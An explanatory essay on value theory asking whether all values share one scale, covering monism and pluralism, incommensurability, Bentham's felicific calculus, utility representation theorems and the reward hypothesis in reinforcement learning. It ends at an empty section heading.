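# Is there one currency of value? Single scales, free-energy analogies and plural accounts of what matters

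## What does it mean to say that value has one currency?

Value theory is the part of philosophy that asks what is good, what makes it good, and how good things compare. People care about friendship, health, justice, comfort and much else, and they constantly give up some of one to get more of another. One of the oldest disputes in value theory is whether a single quantity lies behind all these trades and measures the worth of everything an agent cares about. (An agent is anything that chooses, such as a person, an animal, a firm or a computer program.) Jeremy Bentham, the English founder of utilitarianism, thought the quantity was pleasure. Economists speak of utility, and some biologists of inclusive fitness, an organism's success in passing on its genes, both directly and through relatives.

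The doubts are just as old. Aristotle denied that money was a currency for all value, though he allowed that an agreed unit might do for practical purposes. The word "incommensurable" comes from Greek geometry. According to the philosopher Ruth Chang (2013), in *Incommensurability (and Incomparability)*, the Pythagoreans found that no ratio of whole numbers expresses the length of a square's diagonal relative to its side. Anyone can see that the diagonal is longer, so the missing unit never prevented comparison. The real numbers later put both lengths on one scale, so the Greeks had lacked the right numbers rather than a common measure. Much of the dispute is about whether values are like these lengths.

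At least four different claims go by the name of "one currency":

- Monism: only one kind of thing is valuable in itself.
- The shared unit: many kinds of thing may be valuable in themselves, but one unit measures them all.
- As-if maximisation: an observer could describe the agent's choices as if they maximised some number, whatever really produced them.
- Universal purchasing power: some resource, money being the obvious example, can buy everything else.

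People slide from one to another without noticing, and an argument for one of them is often no argument at all for its neighbour.

### Two candidates for one job

Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, imagine a research-intensive university that wants to appoint an assistant professor. It measures research by the h-index, the largest number h such that the researcher has h papers with at least h citations each, and teaching by students' ratings out of ten. Candidate A has an h-index of 62 and a teaching score of 4, while Candidate B has an h-index of 40 and a teaching score of 7. The choice would be easy if only research or only teaching counted, but the university's guidance is that both do.

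The psychologists Walasek and Brown think the committee is now stuck. A leads by 22 on one measure and B leads by 3 on the other, and they believe there is no overarching scale of "academic quality" on which to compare a lead in research with a lead in teaching.

### One good or several

Monism is a claim about final value, the value a thing has for its own sake. A thing has instrumental value when it is good for what it brings about, as a vaccination is good for the sake of health. For Bentham, only pleasure had final value, and friendship or knowledge mattered for the pleasure in them. Pluralists hold that there are at least two final values, which do not reduce to each other or to some "supervalue" behind them. On Chang's account, one value reduces to another if having the first is nothing more than having the second. A painting's beauty would reduce to pleasure if being beautiful meant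 only pleasing the people who look at it.

Nearly everyone accepts that many different things are good, but people disagree about whether there is one fundamental value or several. Elinor Mason, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Value Pluralism* (2006), calls a view foundationally pluralist only if it has several fundamental values. G. E. Moore thought that many kinds of things are good but that they all share one simple property of goodness in different degrees, which makes him a foundational monist. Mason also warns that a singular noun like "well-being" may refer to a bundle of pleasure, health and a sense of achievement, in which case a theory on which only well-being matters is monist in name only.

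A monist dean who believed that only pleasure has final value would treat the h-index and the ratings as evidence of how much pleasure appointing A or B would produce among students, readers and whoever benefits from the research. Once the dean knew those totals, there would be no other final value to consider. Monism does not determine who should get the job, and these two scores could hardly settle it. A dean who says that only academic quality counts also sounds like a monist, but may be using one name for two things.

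Even if all value comes down to amounts of one thing, as monism holds, comparing the amounts may not settle whether one option is better than another or equally good. Chang's *Introduction* to a 1997 collection of essays on the subject gives two reasons for this doubt. The first comes from John Stuart Mill, Bentham's successor, who held that pleasures differ in quality as well as amount. Perhaps the wallowing pleasure of lying in the sun is neither better nor worse than the sharp pleasure of long-awaited good news, nor exactly as good. The second is that more of a value is not always better, even when judged by that value, as when someone is too friendly.

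So a monist can consistently find two pleasures incomparable, but the position is awkward. If quality matters as well as amount, then pleasures are good partly because of something other than their amount, which looks a lot like a second value. Mason reports Chang's later remark that the more complexity a monist admits in the good, the closer the view comes to pluralism. Bentham's cruder monism, on which more pleasure is always better, gives complete comparability if pleasure really comes in amounts.

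### A shared unit

Pluralism leaves open whether different values can be measured on a common scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, like the finishing places in a race, while a cardinal scale also gives the size of the gaps. Some cardinal scales, called interval scales, have no true zero. On the Fahrenheit scale, water boils 180 degrees above the melting point of ice, but 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10. Ratio scales, such as length in feet, have a true zero, so a two-foot stick is twice as long as a one-foot stick. Chang calls two values commensurable if some cardinal scale measures both, and incommensurable if none does.

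Now suppose the committee members value good research and good teaching each for its own sake, and agree that one teaching point is worth *w* points of h-index. A's total is 62 + 4*w* and B's is 40 + 7*w*, so B wins if *w* is greater than about 7.3. With *w* at 5, A wins by 82 to 75, and with *w* at 10, B wins by 110 to 102. The members can agree on a fixed exchange rate and still be pluralists, because they don't have to believe that research and teaching are the same good, or that both are good for the sake of some third thing.

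The philosopher James Griffin defended something like this in general. He argued that even without a super-value there can be a "super-scale", since people can rank very different goods by their worth to a life. Mason finds it hard to see what "worth to one's life" could be if not a super-value. The committee faces a milder version of her question. If someone asks why *w* is 10 and not 5, the members can point to something that research and teaching both serve, which takes them some way towards monism. They can also say that nothing further explains the number, which is consistent but not very satisfying. Multiplying a rating by *w* also assumes that the step from 4 to 5 is worth as much as the step from 6 to 7, and student questionnaires don't guarantee that.

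Even a good value for *w* would leave the committee far from having one currency for everything. Chang distinguishes weak incommensurability, on which no single unit measures all values, from strong incommensurability, on which no two values share a unit. The weak version is enough to refute the shared-unit claim, and it could be true even if research and teaching could be traded at a constant rate. She also thinks it is enough to make cost–benefit analysis inaccurate, for example when a government weighs the lives a safety rule would save against the price of the equipment. In 1997, however, Chang suggested that such methods could work without a precise unit as long as the options were comparable.

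### Better, but not by any amount

Two options are comparable if some positive relation holds between them. The familiar positive relations are "better than", "worse than" and "equally good", and Chang has proposed a fourth, parity. "Not better than" does not count, because it rules out one relation without establishing how the options do compare.

A comparison also needs a respect in which it holds, which Chang calls the covering consideration. Oranges are better than apples at preventing scurvy, but asking which is better without naming a respect is like asking whether a stick is greater than a billiard ball without mentioning length or mass. Sometimes the covering consideration does not apply to the things being compared, as tastiness does not apply to the number four or the colour blue. Philosophers call such pairs noncomparable and worry little about them.

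When one job candidate is plainly the better researcher and another is plainly the better teacher, it is hard to say whether some further consideration, such as merit as a member of this department, covers both research and teaching. Walasek and Brown say that none does, and conclude that selectors who look at this pair in isolation must pick either research or teaching and decide by that. Chang is more willing to accept that one consideration can cover others. Her example is philosophical talent, which has originality, insight and clarity of thought as parts, and which people do use to judge philosophers. One can fairly ask what fixes the weights of these parts. Mason mentions the possibility that they are simply stipulated, as a martini is by definition a certain proportion of gin to vermouth, but objects that such a stipulation would not explain much.

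Commensurable options are always comparable, because they can be measured in a common unit to see which has more. But options can be comparable without being commensurable, as Chang argues in *Value Incomparability and Incommensurability* using the example of justice and mercy. Probably no unit measures both, yet a policy of proportional punishment does more for a state's legitimacy than a traffic warden's merciful decision not to write one parking ticket.

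Appointments work the same way. Almost any committee at a research university would prefer A to a candidate C with an h-index of 2 and a teaching score of 4.5, without having agreed on an exchange rate. This preference implies that a teaching point is worth less than 120 h-index points, but that limit doesn't supply a common unit. A committee might also agree only that a teaching point is worth between 8 and 12 h-index points. It would then rank B above A, by anything from 2 to 14 points. Or it could use teaching only to break ties in research, which would let it rank every possible pair of candidates without an exchange rate.

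These cases show that the lack of a common unit does not by itself imply that there is no way of deciding between A and B. Walasek and Brown do not quite make that inference, because they call two values incommensurable only if there is no higher-level scale on which to compare them. On that definition the committee's trouble follows almost at once, but the definition is also much harder to satisfy. They would have to show that research and teaching lack even a rough common ranking, and a comparison like that of A with C suggests that there is one.

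The terminology in this literature is inconsistent. Andersson and Hsieh (2025), in their revision of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, call two options incommensurable when neither is better and they are not equally good, and incomparable when no positive relation holds between them. The 2021 revision of the same entry (2007) had recommended keeping "incommensurable" for the lack of a cardinal scale. Joseph Raz, whose work started much of the modern debate, used the two words interchangeably. Chang's usage has the advantage of a separate word for each question.

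### Choosing as if by number

The as-if claim concerns descriptions of choice and needs a little mathematics. A ranking of options by the relation "at least as good as" is a preorder if the relation is reflexive (every option is at least as good as itself) and transitive (if X is at least as good as Y, and Y as Z, then X is at least as good as Z). Two options tie if each is at least as good as the other, and they are unranked if neither is. A preorder is complete if it leaves no pair unranked.

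For example, a rule might count one candidate as at least as good as another only if he or she scores at least as high on both measures. This rule gives an incomplete preorder. It places someone with 65 and 7 above both A and B, but leaves A and B unranked against each other. A and B are not tied, because then anyone above A would also be above B, and someone with 63 and 4 is above A but unranked against B.

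Of any two real numbers, one is larger or they are equal, so an agent who ranks everything by one number cannot leave any pair unranked. Preferences that do rank every pair may be easy to represent this way. If the committee appoints A, we can assign 1 to A and 0 to B, and the committee has chosen the option with the higher number. The numbers 17 and −3 would work equally well, because only the order matters. We can't infer from these numbers whether the members care about one thing or two, or whether they applied any exchange rate between research and teaching.

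Many economists are content with an as-if interpretation of utility. As Walasek and Brown explain, utility on this interpretation need not correspond to any measurable mental state. It is a convenient way to describe choices, and it works only as far as the choices are consistent. If a committee preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A, no assignment of numbers could represent its preferences, because A's number would have to be larger than itself. A committee of monists could have such preferences if they were bad at estimating pleasure. Consistency is also easier to observe than completeness. The university had to appoint somebody, so we cannot tell from the choice of A whether the members ranked A higher or picked one of two people they could not rank.

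### Buying everything else

Calling value a currency causes confusion because money is literally a currency. Adam Smith, David Ricardo and Karl Marx all distinguished a good's use value, which is its worth to someone who uses it, from its exchange value, which is what it can be traded for. On Walasek and Brown's reading, Marx took use values to be incommensurable and explained the rates at which goods exchange by the labour that goes into producing them. Two goods with the same price can be worth very different amounts to the person choosing between them, whether or not that explanation is right.

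If A and B would both accept the same salary, the university knows what each would cost but still doesn't know whom to appoint. With more money, it could hire both, pay for A to have lessons in teaching, or pay for B to take time off to write more papers. Each of these adds an option without ranking the original two.

Purchasing power also does not track final value. A resource buys only what someone is willing to sell, and Chang points out that there seems to be a norm against being prepared to sell one's friends for the right price. A hedonist can therefore deny that money buys every pleasure, and a pluralist who recognizes ten irreducible goods can accept that money buys all of them if they are all for sale.

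## Why think that everything worth caring about shares one scale?

Bentham wanted to measure pleasure because he was writing laws. Legislators steer people with the prospect of pleasure and pain, so he thought they should know how strong a given pleasure or pain is. In *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation* (1789), he gave a procedure for measuring this, which later writers named the felicific calculus.

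### Bentham's sum

For Bentham, the value of a pleasure to one person depends on its intensity, its duration, how certain it is and how soon it will come. When judging an act that produces the pleasure, he also counts fecundity, the chance that more pleasure will follow, and purity, the chance that pain will not. The legislator adds up one person's pleasures, subtracts the pains, does the same for everyone else the act affects, and adds the balances together.

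Suppose a town is considering closing its tavern two hours earlier. Each of 20 drinkers would lose two hours of pleasure at intensity 4 but avoid a three-hour hangover at intensity 1, for a net loss of 5. Each of 30 neighbours would otherwise have an even chance of lying awake through two hours of noise at intensity 3, so closing early is worth 3 to each of them. The drinkers would lose 100 and the neighbours would gain 90, so the tavern keeps its current hours. Bentham's chapter has no formula for combining intensity, duration and probability, but multiplying them is the natural reading. Bentham did not expect anyone to do this calculation before every decision, but he thought a judgement is more exact the closer it comes to the full procedure.

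As an argument for one scale, this comes to:

1. Pleasure is the only thing good in itself, and pain the only thing bad in itself.
2. Pleasures and pains have sizes that we can add and subtract, within one life and between lives.
3. So the worth of anything is the pleasure it brings minus the pain.

Most of the difficulty with premise 2 comes from intensity, which has no unit, unlike hours and probabilities. The tavern case depends on intensity, because if the noise has intensity 4 instead of 3, the neighbours gain 120 and the tavern closes early. Bentham's evidence that people already reason his way is the price of land, which is higher the longer the buyer will hold it, the more certain they are to get it and the sooner they will get it. But land prices provide no evidence about intensity. Bentham concedes that buyers and sellers ignore the intensity of the pleasures because it depends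 on what each owner will do with the land.

Bentham knew this was a problem. Quinn (2013), in *Bentham on Mensuration*, quotes a manuscript in which Bentham wrote that pleasure, unlike money, has no parts we can count. In an essay on lotteries, Bentham admitted that it is hard to equate something valuable mainly for its intensity with something valuable mainly for its duration. But he could not believe that a moment's disappointment over a losing ticket outweighs the long hope before it, so he was apparently willing to compare them without a unit.

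Elsewhere Bentham fell back on money as the only exact measure that most pleasures allow. But an extra pound brings less happiness to a rich person than to a poor one, which Bentham knew, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jeremy Bentham* (2015) explains. To correct for this, a legislator would have to know how much happiness a pound brings to each person, which is what the money was supposed to measure. Mitchell's *Bentham's felicific calculus* (1918) counts money's role as a common denominator among the system's postulates, along with the assumptions that intensity can be expressed as a number and that different people's happiness can be added together.

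### Higher pleasures

Mill thought that pleasures differ in quality, and he ranked those of the intellect and the arts above those of the body. In *Utilitarianism* (1861) he proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who know both. If they would not give up one for any amount of the other that they are capable of enjoying, it is the higher pleasure. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that this tends to undermine Bentham's method of adding up pleasures. It also cites commentators who think Mill and Bentham were closer, since intensity and purity are also qualities of pleasures and may still be measurable.

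A single scale can pass Mill's test. Let the first hour of sunbathing be worth 5, the second 2.5, the third 1.25 and so on. The total never reaches 10, so an hour of poetry worth 11 beats any amount of sunbathing. If the later hours are worth less because sunbathing gets boring, Bentham can accept every number, but then three people who sunbathe for an hour each have a total of 15, which beats the poetry. If the later hours are just as pleasant and still worth less, value is something other than the amount of pleasure, and though there may still be one scale, it isn't Bentham's.

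Pleasures also seem to have no single feeling in common. Eating a bagel feels very different from discussing philosophy, and it is hard to find a sensation that both produce to some degree. A hedonist can avoid the problem by defining pleasure as whatever attracts people. The economist W. S. Jevons, whom Quinn quotes, observed that if we call every attractive motive a pleasure, nobody can deny that pleasure and pain govern all actions. But "more pleasure" then just means "more attractive", so the scale describes people's choices without explaining them.

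### Regret for the lesser good

Pluralists have another argument against monism, from regret. The philosopher Michael Stocker (1996) is interested in regret about an option that you could have taken and rightly turned down. A commentator in BEARS, the online review that hosted the debate, sets out his reasoning roughly like this:

1. Such regret is sometimes rational.
2. It is rational only if the option you turned down had something good that the better option lacked.
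3. If both options offered only amounts of one value, the better option lacked nothing.
4. So there is more than one value.

Premise 3 is right about a choice between £5 and £10, but Thomas Hurka (1996), himself a pluralist, thinks it is wrong in general. Suppose you can give ten units of pleasure to one person or five to another, and you choose the ten. The second person's five units are not part of the first person's ten, so you can regret not giving them even if pleasure is the only value. Hooker (1996) contrasts this with a choice between giving someone pleasure X and giving the same person both X and Y. If you give both, you have nothing to regret, because the person still gets X.

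Hurka extends the point to pleasures at different times and to pleasures that feel different, like the bagel and the philosophy. He thinks your attitudes should be in proportion to the goods, so that you are gladder about the greater one than sorry to miss the lesser.

Stocker replied that Hurka's monist is really a pluralist. He argued that nobody would rationally regret seeing *Fargo* at the cinema on 68th Street because they missed the same pleasure at the one on 83rd Street. If it matters who gets the pleasure, then for Stocker each person is a separate locus of value. He also warned that a clever theorist can make any theory look monistic by moving the differences between goods into the rule that leads from goods to right action. Hurka answered that a theory is monistic if it has a single explanation of why good things are good. He said that counting values by looking at the rule assumes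 what Stocker needed to prove.

Hurka seems right about different people. Someone who can save only one of two drowning strangers may grieve for the other without thinking that the two lives were good in different ways. His claim about different feelings is less convincing. If the bagel is good only because it is pleasant, it isn't clear why its particular taste should give anyone a reason to miss it.

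Stocker also raises a psychological objection in *Plural and Conflicting Values*, that people who regret every good they could have had are narcissistic, grandiose or too hard on themselves. The blog post *Satisficing and Salience* (2009) gives the natural reply that such regret may well be bad for people without being evidence that maximisers are wrong about value.

Even if Stocker wins, he has refuted only monism, and pluralists can still have a shared unit.

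### An umpire for conflicting principles

Mill argued in *A System of Logic* that if people had several ultimate principles, the same act could be right by one and wrong by another. They would then need a more general principle to settle the conflict, and that principle would be the real standard. Henry Sidgwick reached a similar view in *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) by examining ordinary moral rules. He thought that when the duty to keep a promise conflicts with another duty, people decide by considering the effects on happiness.

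The argument assumes that principles conflict and that only a higher principle can settle a conflict rationally. It doesn't follow that the same principle settles every conflict, just as every tennis match can have an umpire without one person umpiring them all. Mill could reply that two tie-breaking principles may themselves conflict, so one principle must ultimately rank above all the others.

What settles a conflict between values need not be a quantity, though. "Keep your promises unless a life is at stake" settles many conflicts without any unit. It may not even have to be a principle. A judge who weighs a newspaper's freedom against a patient's privacy has no formula, but she can give reasons and compare earlier cases, and a higher court can correct her. Mill worried that without a common standard people would favour themselves and their friends. That is a serious worry, but it also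 applies to Bentham's legislator, since somebody has to decide whether the noise from the tavern is a 3 or a 4.

Sidgwick himself could not resolve the conflict between duty and self-interest. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on incommensurable values explains, he thought that the two rest on different basic principles and can require incompatible acts. This is awkward for the single scale because he measured both in happiness. If an act would lower your happiness by 5 units and raise strangers' by 8, you can know both amounts and still not know whether you have more reason to promote your own happiness or everyone's.

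### No choice without comparison

Donald Regan, a philosopher sympathetic to Moore, defended complete comparability in a chapter of Chang's 1997 collection. This is the view that of any two things, either one is better or they are exactly equal. He argued roughly that a justified choice of A over B needs a reason for A *rather than* B, and that when there are reasons for both, only a comparison of their value can provide it. He added that people do make justified choices between very different goods, so those goods must be comparable. In *Comparison and the justification of choice*, Chang calls it "conventional wisdom" that justified choice requires comparability.

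Jean-Paul Sartre had a pupil who was torn between joining the Free French in England and staying at home with his mother. If he goes, he can say that he did it for France, but France would have been just as good a reason to go even if he had stayed. On Regan's view, he has explained why fighting is worthwhile but not why he chose it over staying with his mother. Raz thinks this explanation is enough, because the reasons on both sides are undefeated and the pupil acts rationally whichever he follows. The economist Amartya Sen similarly requires only that people choose an option that is no worse than any other.

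By Raz's standard the pupil is not irrational, but the standard does not give Regan the contrast he asked for. There may be no such contrast, in which case fewer choices are fully justified than people like to think. That is disappointing but not contradictory. Regan needs us to be confident that choices like the pupil's are fully justified, but people tend to be least confident about these choices.

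### From comparison to a common scale

Even if Regan is right, he has shown only that we can rank options. Reiff (2013), in *Incommensurability and moral value*, argues that values can be compared only if they share a scale. Together, the two claims would put everything we choose between on a common scale, though Reiff himself rejects full commensurability.

Reiff considers two ways of comparing values without a scale. One is lexical priority, on which any gain in one value outranks every gain in another. He asks how anyone could know which value comes first without measuring both against something. The other is to say that one unit of A is worth more than infinitely many units of B. If every unit of B has the same positive value, the total is infinite and A cannot exceed it. If the units shrink fast enough, as the hours of sunbathing did, the total is finite and A and B share a scale. More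 generally, Reiff thinks that "X is more valuable than Y" makes sense only with some reference value, and that a reference value implies a common scale.

That last step needs more support. Geologists can rank minerals by seeing which scratches which. For example, diamond scratches corundum, and corundum scratches quartz. The minerals differ in a definite respect, hardness, but the test gives only an order and no unit. Reiff rejects the distinction between ranking and measuring, and he can call any order a scale, but a currency requires much more than an order. His list of alternatives is also incomplete, since Chang's comparison of proportional punishment with the merciful traffic warden requires neither lexical priority nor infinite value.

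Reiff's own objection to a single scale is about compensation. If everything were commensurable and resources were unlimited, a wrongdoer could always compensate a victim so fully that the victim would be indifferent between being harmed and compensated and never being harmed. Nobody would then have a reason to avoid harming people instead of harming them and paying, and morality would only determine how much compensation each harm required. Most people think torture is wrong even if the torturer pays, so Reiff concludes that ordinary morality presupposes incommensurable values.

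A defender of the single scale can reply that an act may be wrong for reasons other than the value of its results. Someone who secretly takes £50 from a stranger's wallet and later puts back £60 has still done wrong, even though the loss and the repayment are measured on the same scale. Reiff would probably say that the stranger also lost a choice, and that no amount of money makes up for it.

### Where exchange rates come from

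People trade one good for another all the time, which suggests that they have exchange rates even if they never work them out. Reiff mentions a parent who takes a better-paid job in another city and sees the children only at weekends. The argument is that whoever gives up one good for another values the second at least as much, that enough such choices would narrow the rate to a number, and that the number must therefore have been there all along. (Some researchers argue in a similar way that animal behaviour forces a common currency.)

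Suppose the job pays £20,000 more a year and means 200 fewer days with the children. If the parent who took it has a rate for exchanging days for money, that rate is at most £100 a day. But the parent, like the appointing university, may have picked without ranking the options, in which case there was no rate.

People also refuse to trade some things for any amount of money. Raz observed that most parents would be appalled by an offer of money for their child. Reiff adds that this can't be just because children are worth more than money, since parents would then be willing to buy them. A defender of the single scale might answer that parents who considered such offers would be worse parents, so refusing has great value. That would explain the refusal, but so would Raz's view that parents cannot compare their children with money and still think of them in the same way.

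Choosing can also create a rate. Chang thinks that when the reasons we are given don't settle a choice, we can commit ourselves to an option and so create a new reason for it. The parent who has moved for work may then judge later offers by a standard that began with the move. The philosopher John Broome accepts that decisions sometimes create value but doubts that they always do. Later choices can't easily show whether the parent discovered a rate or created one, because they would look equally consistent either way. The parent's repeated answers from before the move would be better evidence.

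Some rates clearly begin with a decision. Quinn notes that Bentham converted prison time into fines using the offender's average daily earnings, so ten days in prison would equal a twenty-shilling fine for someone who earned two shillings a day. Courts could apply that rate consistently for years, but it measures lost wages, and ten days in a cell may be much worse than losing twenty shillings.

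## When can an agent's aims be written as a single number?

Decision theorists start with an agent's ranking of options and ask whether any set of numbers would reproduce it, with the better option in every pair getting the higher number and tied options getting equal numbers. A representation theorem is a proof that every ranking of a certain kind has such numbers. A court that equates ten days in prison with twenty shillings works the other way, starting with a rate and using it to rank sentences.

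### Rankings without risk

If there are finitely many options, any complete and transitive ranking of them can be written as numbers, with higher numbers for better options. One way is to give each option the number of options it is at least as good as, including itself. With five options and no ties, the best gets 5 and the worst gets 1.

With infinitely many options, some of these counts may be infinite, but if we can put the options in a list, we can add up weights instead. We give the first option a weight of 1/2, the second 1/4, the third 1/8 and so on, and let each option's number be the total weight of all the options it is at least as good as. If X is better than Y, X's total includes everything in Y's total plus the weight of X itself, so X's number is higher.

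Amounts of time and money can vary continuously, and Georg Cantor proved in the nineteenth century that no list contains every real number between 0 and 1. For these cases economists use a theorem that Gérard Debreu published in 1954. Suppose the options are bundles of goods, such as 30 hours of leisure and £600 a week, and the ranking is complete, transitive and continuous. Continuity means that if every bundle in a sequence is at least as good as X, and the sequence approaches a bundle Y, then Y is also at least as good as X, and likewise for "at most as good as". Debreu proved that some continuous function then assigns each bundle a real number so that the order of the numbers matches the ranking.

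As with the numbers for A and B, only the order matters, so we can't use the function to tell a hedonist from a pluralist who ranks every bundle the same way.

### A complete ranking that no number fits

The university with a post to fill could rank candidates by research and use teaching only to break ties. This is called lexical priority, and a single number can represent it for the measures the university uses. The h-index is a whole number and the teaching score is at most 10, so the university can add one eleventh of the teaching score to the h-index. Candidate A then gets about 62.4 and Candidate B about 40.6. The teaching part is always less than 1, so it can never outweigh a difference in research.

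Now suppose research and teaching scores can each be any real number from 0 to 1, so that the possible candidates fill a unit square. Write (*x*, *y*) for a candidate with research score *x* and teaching score *y*. No assignment of real numbers represents the same rule on this square:

1. Suppose some function *u* did. For any research score *x*, the candidate (*x*, 1) is better than (*x*, 0), so *u*(*x*, 1) is greater than *u*(*x*, 0). Between these two numbers lies an interval, which belongs to *x*.
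2. Take any higher research score *z*. Even the worst teacher with score *z* beats the best teacher with score *x*, so *u*(*z*, 0) is greater than *u*(*x*, 1). The interval for *z* therefore starts above the end of the interval for *x*, and the two don't overlap.
3. So every real number between 0 and 1 has its own interval, and no two of these intervals overlap.
4. Every interval contains a fraction, meaning a ratio of whole numbers. Since the intervals don't overlap, we can pick a different fraction for each research score.
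5. But we can put all the fractions in a list, so we could also list all the research scores between 0 and 1. Cantor proved that this is impossible, so *u* does not exist.

The ranking is complete and transitive, so it must violate Debreu's continuity condition. Candidates who cannot teach at all but have research scores of 0.6, 0.51, 0.501 and so on all rank above (0.5, 1), a candidate who scores 0.5 on research and 1 on teaching. Their scores approach (0.5, 0), which ranks below (0.5, 1).

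Regan's complete comparability could therefore be true of values that no real-valued scale can represent. It is unclear whether anyone has such values, since they would have to give up all of one good for the smallest gain in another. Real measurements also have limited precision, so in practice a single number can always represent the ranking. But if the university recorded research to six decimal places, its formula would have to fit the whole range of teaching into less than a millionth of a research point. The apparent exchange rate between teaching and research would therefore depend on how precisely the university recorded research.

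### Utility from lotteries

John von Neumann, a mathematician, and Oskar Morgenstern, an economist, extended the approach to risk in the 1940s. They considered rankings of lotteries, where a lottery gives each possible outcome some probability. Their conditions, as Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2023), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, set them out, are completeness and transitivity, now applied to lotteries, and two more:

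- Independence: A is at least as good as B exactly when a chance of A, and otherwise C, is at least as good as the same chance of B, and otherwise C.
- Continuity: if A is at least as good as B, and B as C, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B.

Bowling and colleagues illustrate these axioms with an apple, a banana and some chocolate. Suppose you prefer the apple to the banana and the banana to the chocolate. We arbitrarily assign the apple a utility of 1 and the chocolate a utility of 0. To find the banana's utility, we compare getting the banana for sure with a lottery that gives you the apple with probability *p* and otherwise the chocolate. You would presumably take the lottery if *p* were 0.99 and the banana if *p* were 0.01. By continuity, some *p* makes you indifferent, and if it is 0.7, the banana's utility is 0.7.

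Suppose a fair coin pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails. You think a banana is exactly as good as a 0.7 chance of an apple and otherwise chocolate, so by independence we can replace the banana with that lottery. The coin is then as good as a 0.35 chance of an apple and a 0.65 chance of chocolate. Its utility is therefore 0.35, the average of the banana's 0.7 and chocolate's 0. We can reduce every lottery over the three foods to a chance of an apple and otherwise chocolate in the same way, and the better lottery is the one with the higher chance of an apple.

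The general theorem is that a ranking of lotteries satisfies all four axioms if and only if we can assign utilities to outcomes so that the higher-ranked lottery always has the higher expected utility. A lottery's expected utility is the average of its outcomes' utilities, weighted by their probabilities.

We could have started with 132 for the apple and 32 for the chocolate, which would have put the banana at 102. Expected utility would still rank every lottery the same way, as it does whenever we multiply all the utilities by one positive number and add a constant. No other change is sure to preserve the ranking. Utility is therefore an interval scale, like Fahrenheit. The apple has 1.43 times the banana's utility on the first scale and 1.29 times on the second, so this ratio depends only on which scale we chose. But the step from chocolate to banana is 7/3 of the step from banana to apple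 on both scales, because you are indifferent between the banana and a gamble with 7 to 3 odds of getting the apple rather than the chocolate.

Utilities represent an agent's preferences among lotteries, not necessarily how much pleasure the agent gets from each outcome. Suppose you are indifferent between £50 for certain and a 0.7 chance of £100, so that £50 has a utility of 0.7 if £100 has 1 and nothing has 0. Perhaps the second £50 would give you less pleasure than the first, or perhaps every pound gives you the same pleasure and you dislike gambling. The difference would matter to Bentham, but your utilities are the same either way. Even the use of averages is partly a convention, because ranking lotteries by the cube of their expected utility would produce the same order.

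*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares such numbers to the syntax of a language. On this view, a utility of 4.3 has no meaning by itself, and two utility functions mean the same thing if they represent the same preferences. Deriving a number from the theorem is therefore no evidence that the agent was tracking a quantity. Someone who maximised expected pleasure would satisfy the axioms, but so would someone who consistently balanced ten irreducible goods or followed a friend's table of odds.

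The theorem also gives nobody a reason to accept the axioms. Completeness is the obvious one for a pluralist to reject, and Bowling and colleagues themselves distinguish indifference between two options from having no preference at all. Robert Aumann developed a version of the theory without completeness in 1962. (Whether other people could exploit an agent with incomplete preferences is a separate dispute.)

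### Safety before everything else

Continuity is also open to doubt. In *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025) consider a condition they call Safety First, under which one outcome is so bad that any chance of it makes a lottery worse than every lottery without it. If a robot's designers accept this condition, saving an hour of work never justifies even a one-in-a-billion chance of a catastrophe. But continuity requires some lottery between saving an hour and the catastrophe to be as good as saving no time. No such lottery exists, because any chance of the catastrophe makes a lottery worse than saving no time.

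Any ranking of these three outcomes alone can be represented by numbers. Once lotteries are included, the probability of catastrophe varies continuously, and the argument about intervals applies again. For each probability of catastrophe below 1, saving an hour in the other cases is better than saving nothing, so each probability has its own interval. These intervals can't overlap, because a lower chance of catastrophe is always better. Together, Safety First and independence therefore rule out every real-valued representation, including those that don't use averages.

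Shakerinava and colleagues credit the mathematician Melvin Hausner with showing in 1954 that an agent that satisfies the other three axioms still has a list of utilities, which it compares in order of priority. The second utility then matters only when two options carry exactly the same risk. Someone who took Safety First literally could not drive to the cinema if staying at home were slightly less likely to end in a catastrophe.

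### Aims pursued over time

In reinforcement learning, a branch of AI, an agent learns by trial and error from a reward, a number it receives after each step. In 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the reward hypothesis, which holds that we can think of all goals and purposes as the "maximization of the expected value of the cumulative sum of a received scalar signal".

Bowling and colleagues worked out what one has to assume for the reward hypothesis to be true. They apply the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms to lotteries over histories, where a history is a sequence of observations and actions. The axioms give every history a utility, so it is easy to define the reward for each step as the change that step makes to the history's utility. These rewards add up to the utility of the whole history.

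Calculating a reward may require a memory of everything that has happened, but researchers usually want a Markov reward, which depends only on the agent's latest experience. To get one, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, which concerns timing.

Suppose a step *t*, such as a day's delay at the airport, comes before either a good holiday or a dull one. The axiom requires the delay to multiply the difference in value between any two holidays by the same factor γ(*t*), which lies between 0 and 1. Preferences don't come with differences attached, so the axiom uses lotteries. You must be indifferent between these two:

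- With probability 1/(1 + γ), a delay and then the good holiday. Otherwise, the dull holiday without a delay.
- With probability 1/(1 + γ), a delay and then the dull holiday. Otherwise, the good holiday without a delay.

If γ is 1, both lotteries are 50–50, and you don't mind which holiday the delay comes before. Suppose instead that γ is 0.5, the good holiday is worth 10, the dull one 2, and the delay −1. After a delay, the good holiday is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and the dull one is worth −1 + 0.5 × 2 = 0. The first lottery is then worth 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 2 = 10/3, and the second is worth 2/3 × 0 + 1/3 × 10 = 10/3.

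Bowling and colleagues prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms if and only if there is a Markov reward *r* and a factor γ such that, for a step *t* followed by a history *h*,

*u*(*t*, then *h*) = *r*(*t*) + γ(*t*) × *u*(*h*),

where lotteries over histories still rank by expected utility.

Since γ can't be negative, an earlier step can weaken a preference about what comes later, or remove it, but never reverse it. Yet an ordinary promise can reverse a preference. You might prefer an evening at home to visiting your sister, but if you promised this morning to visit her, you might prefer to go. A reward that depends only on what happens this evening can't capture both preferences, unless the evening's experience includes a reminder of the promise.

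### Two rooms and two cloths

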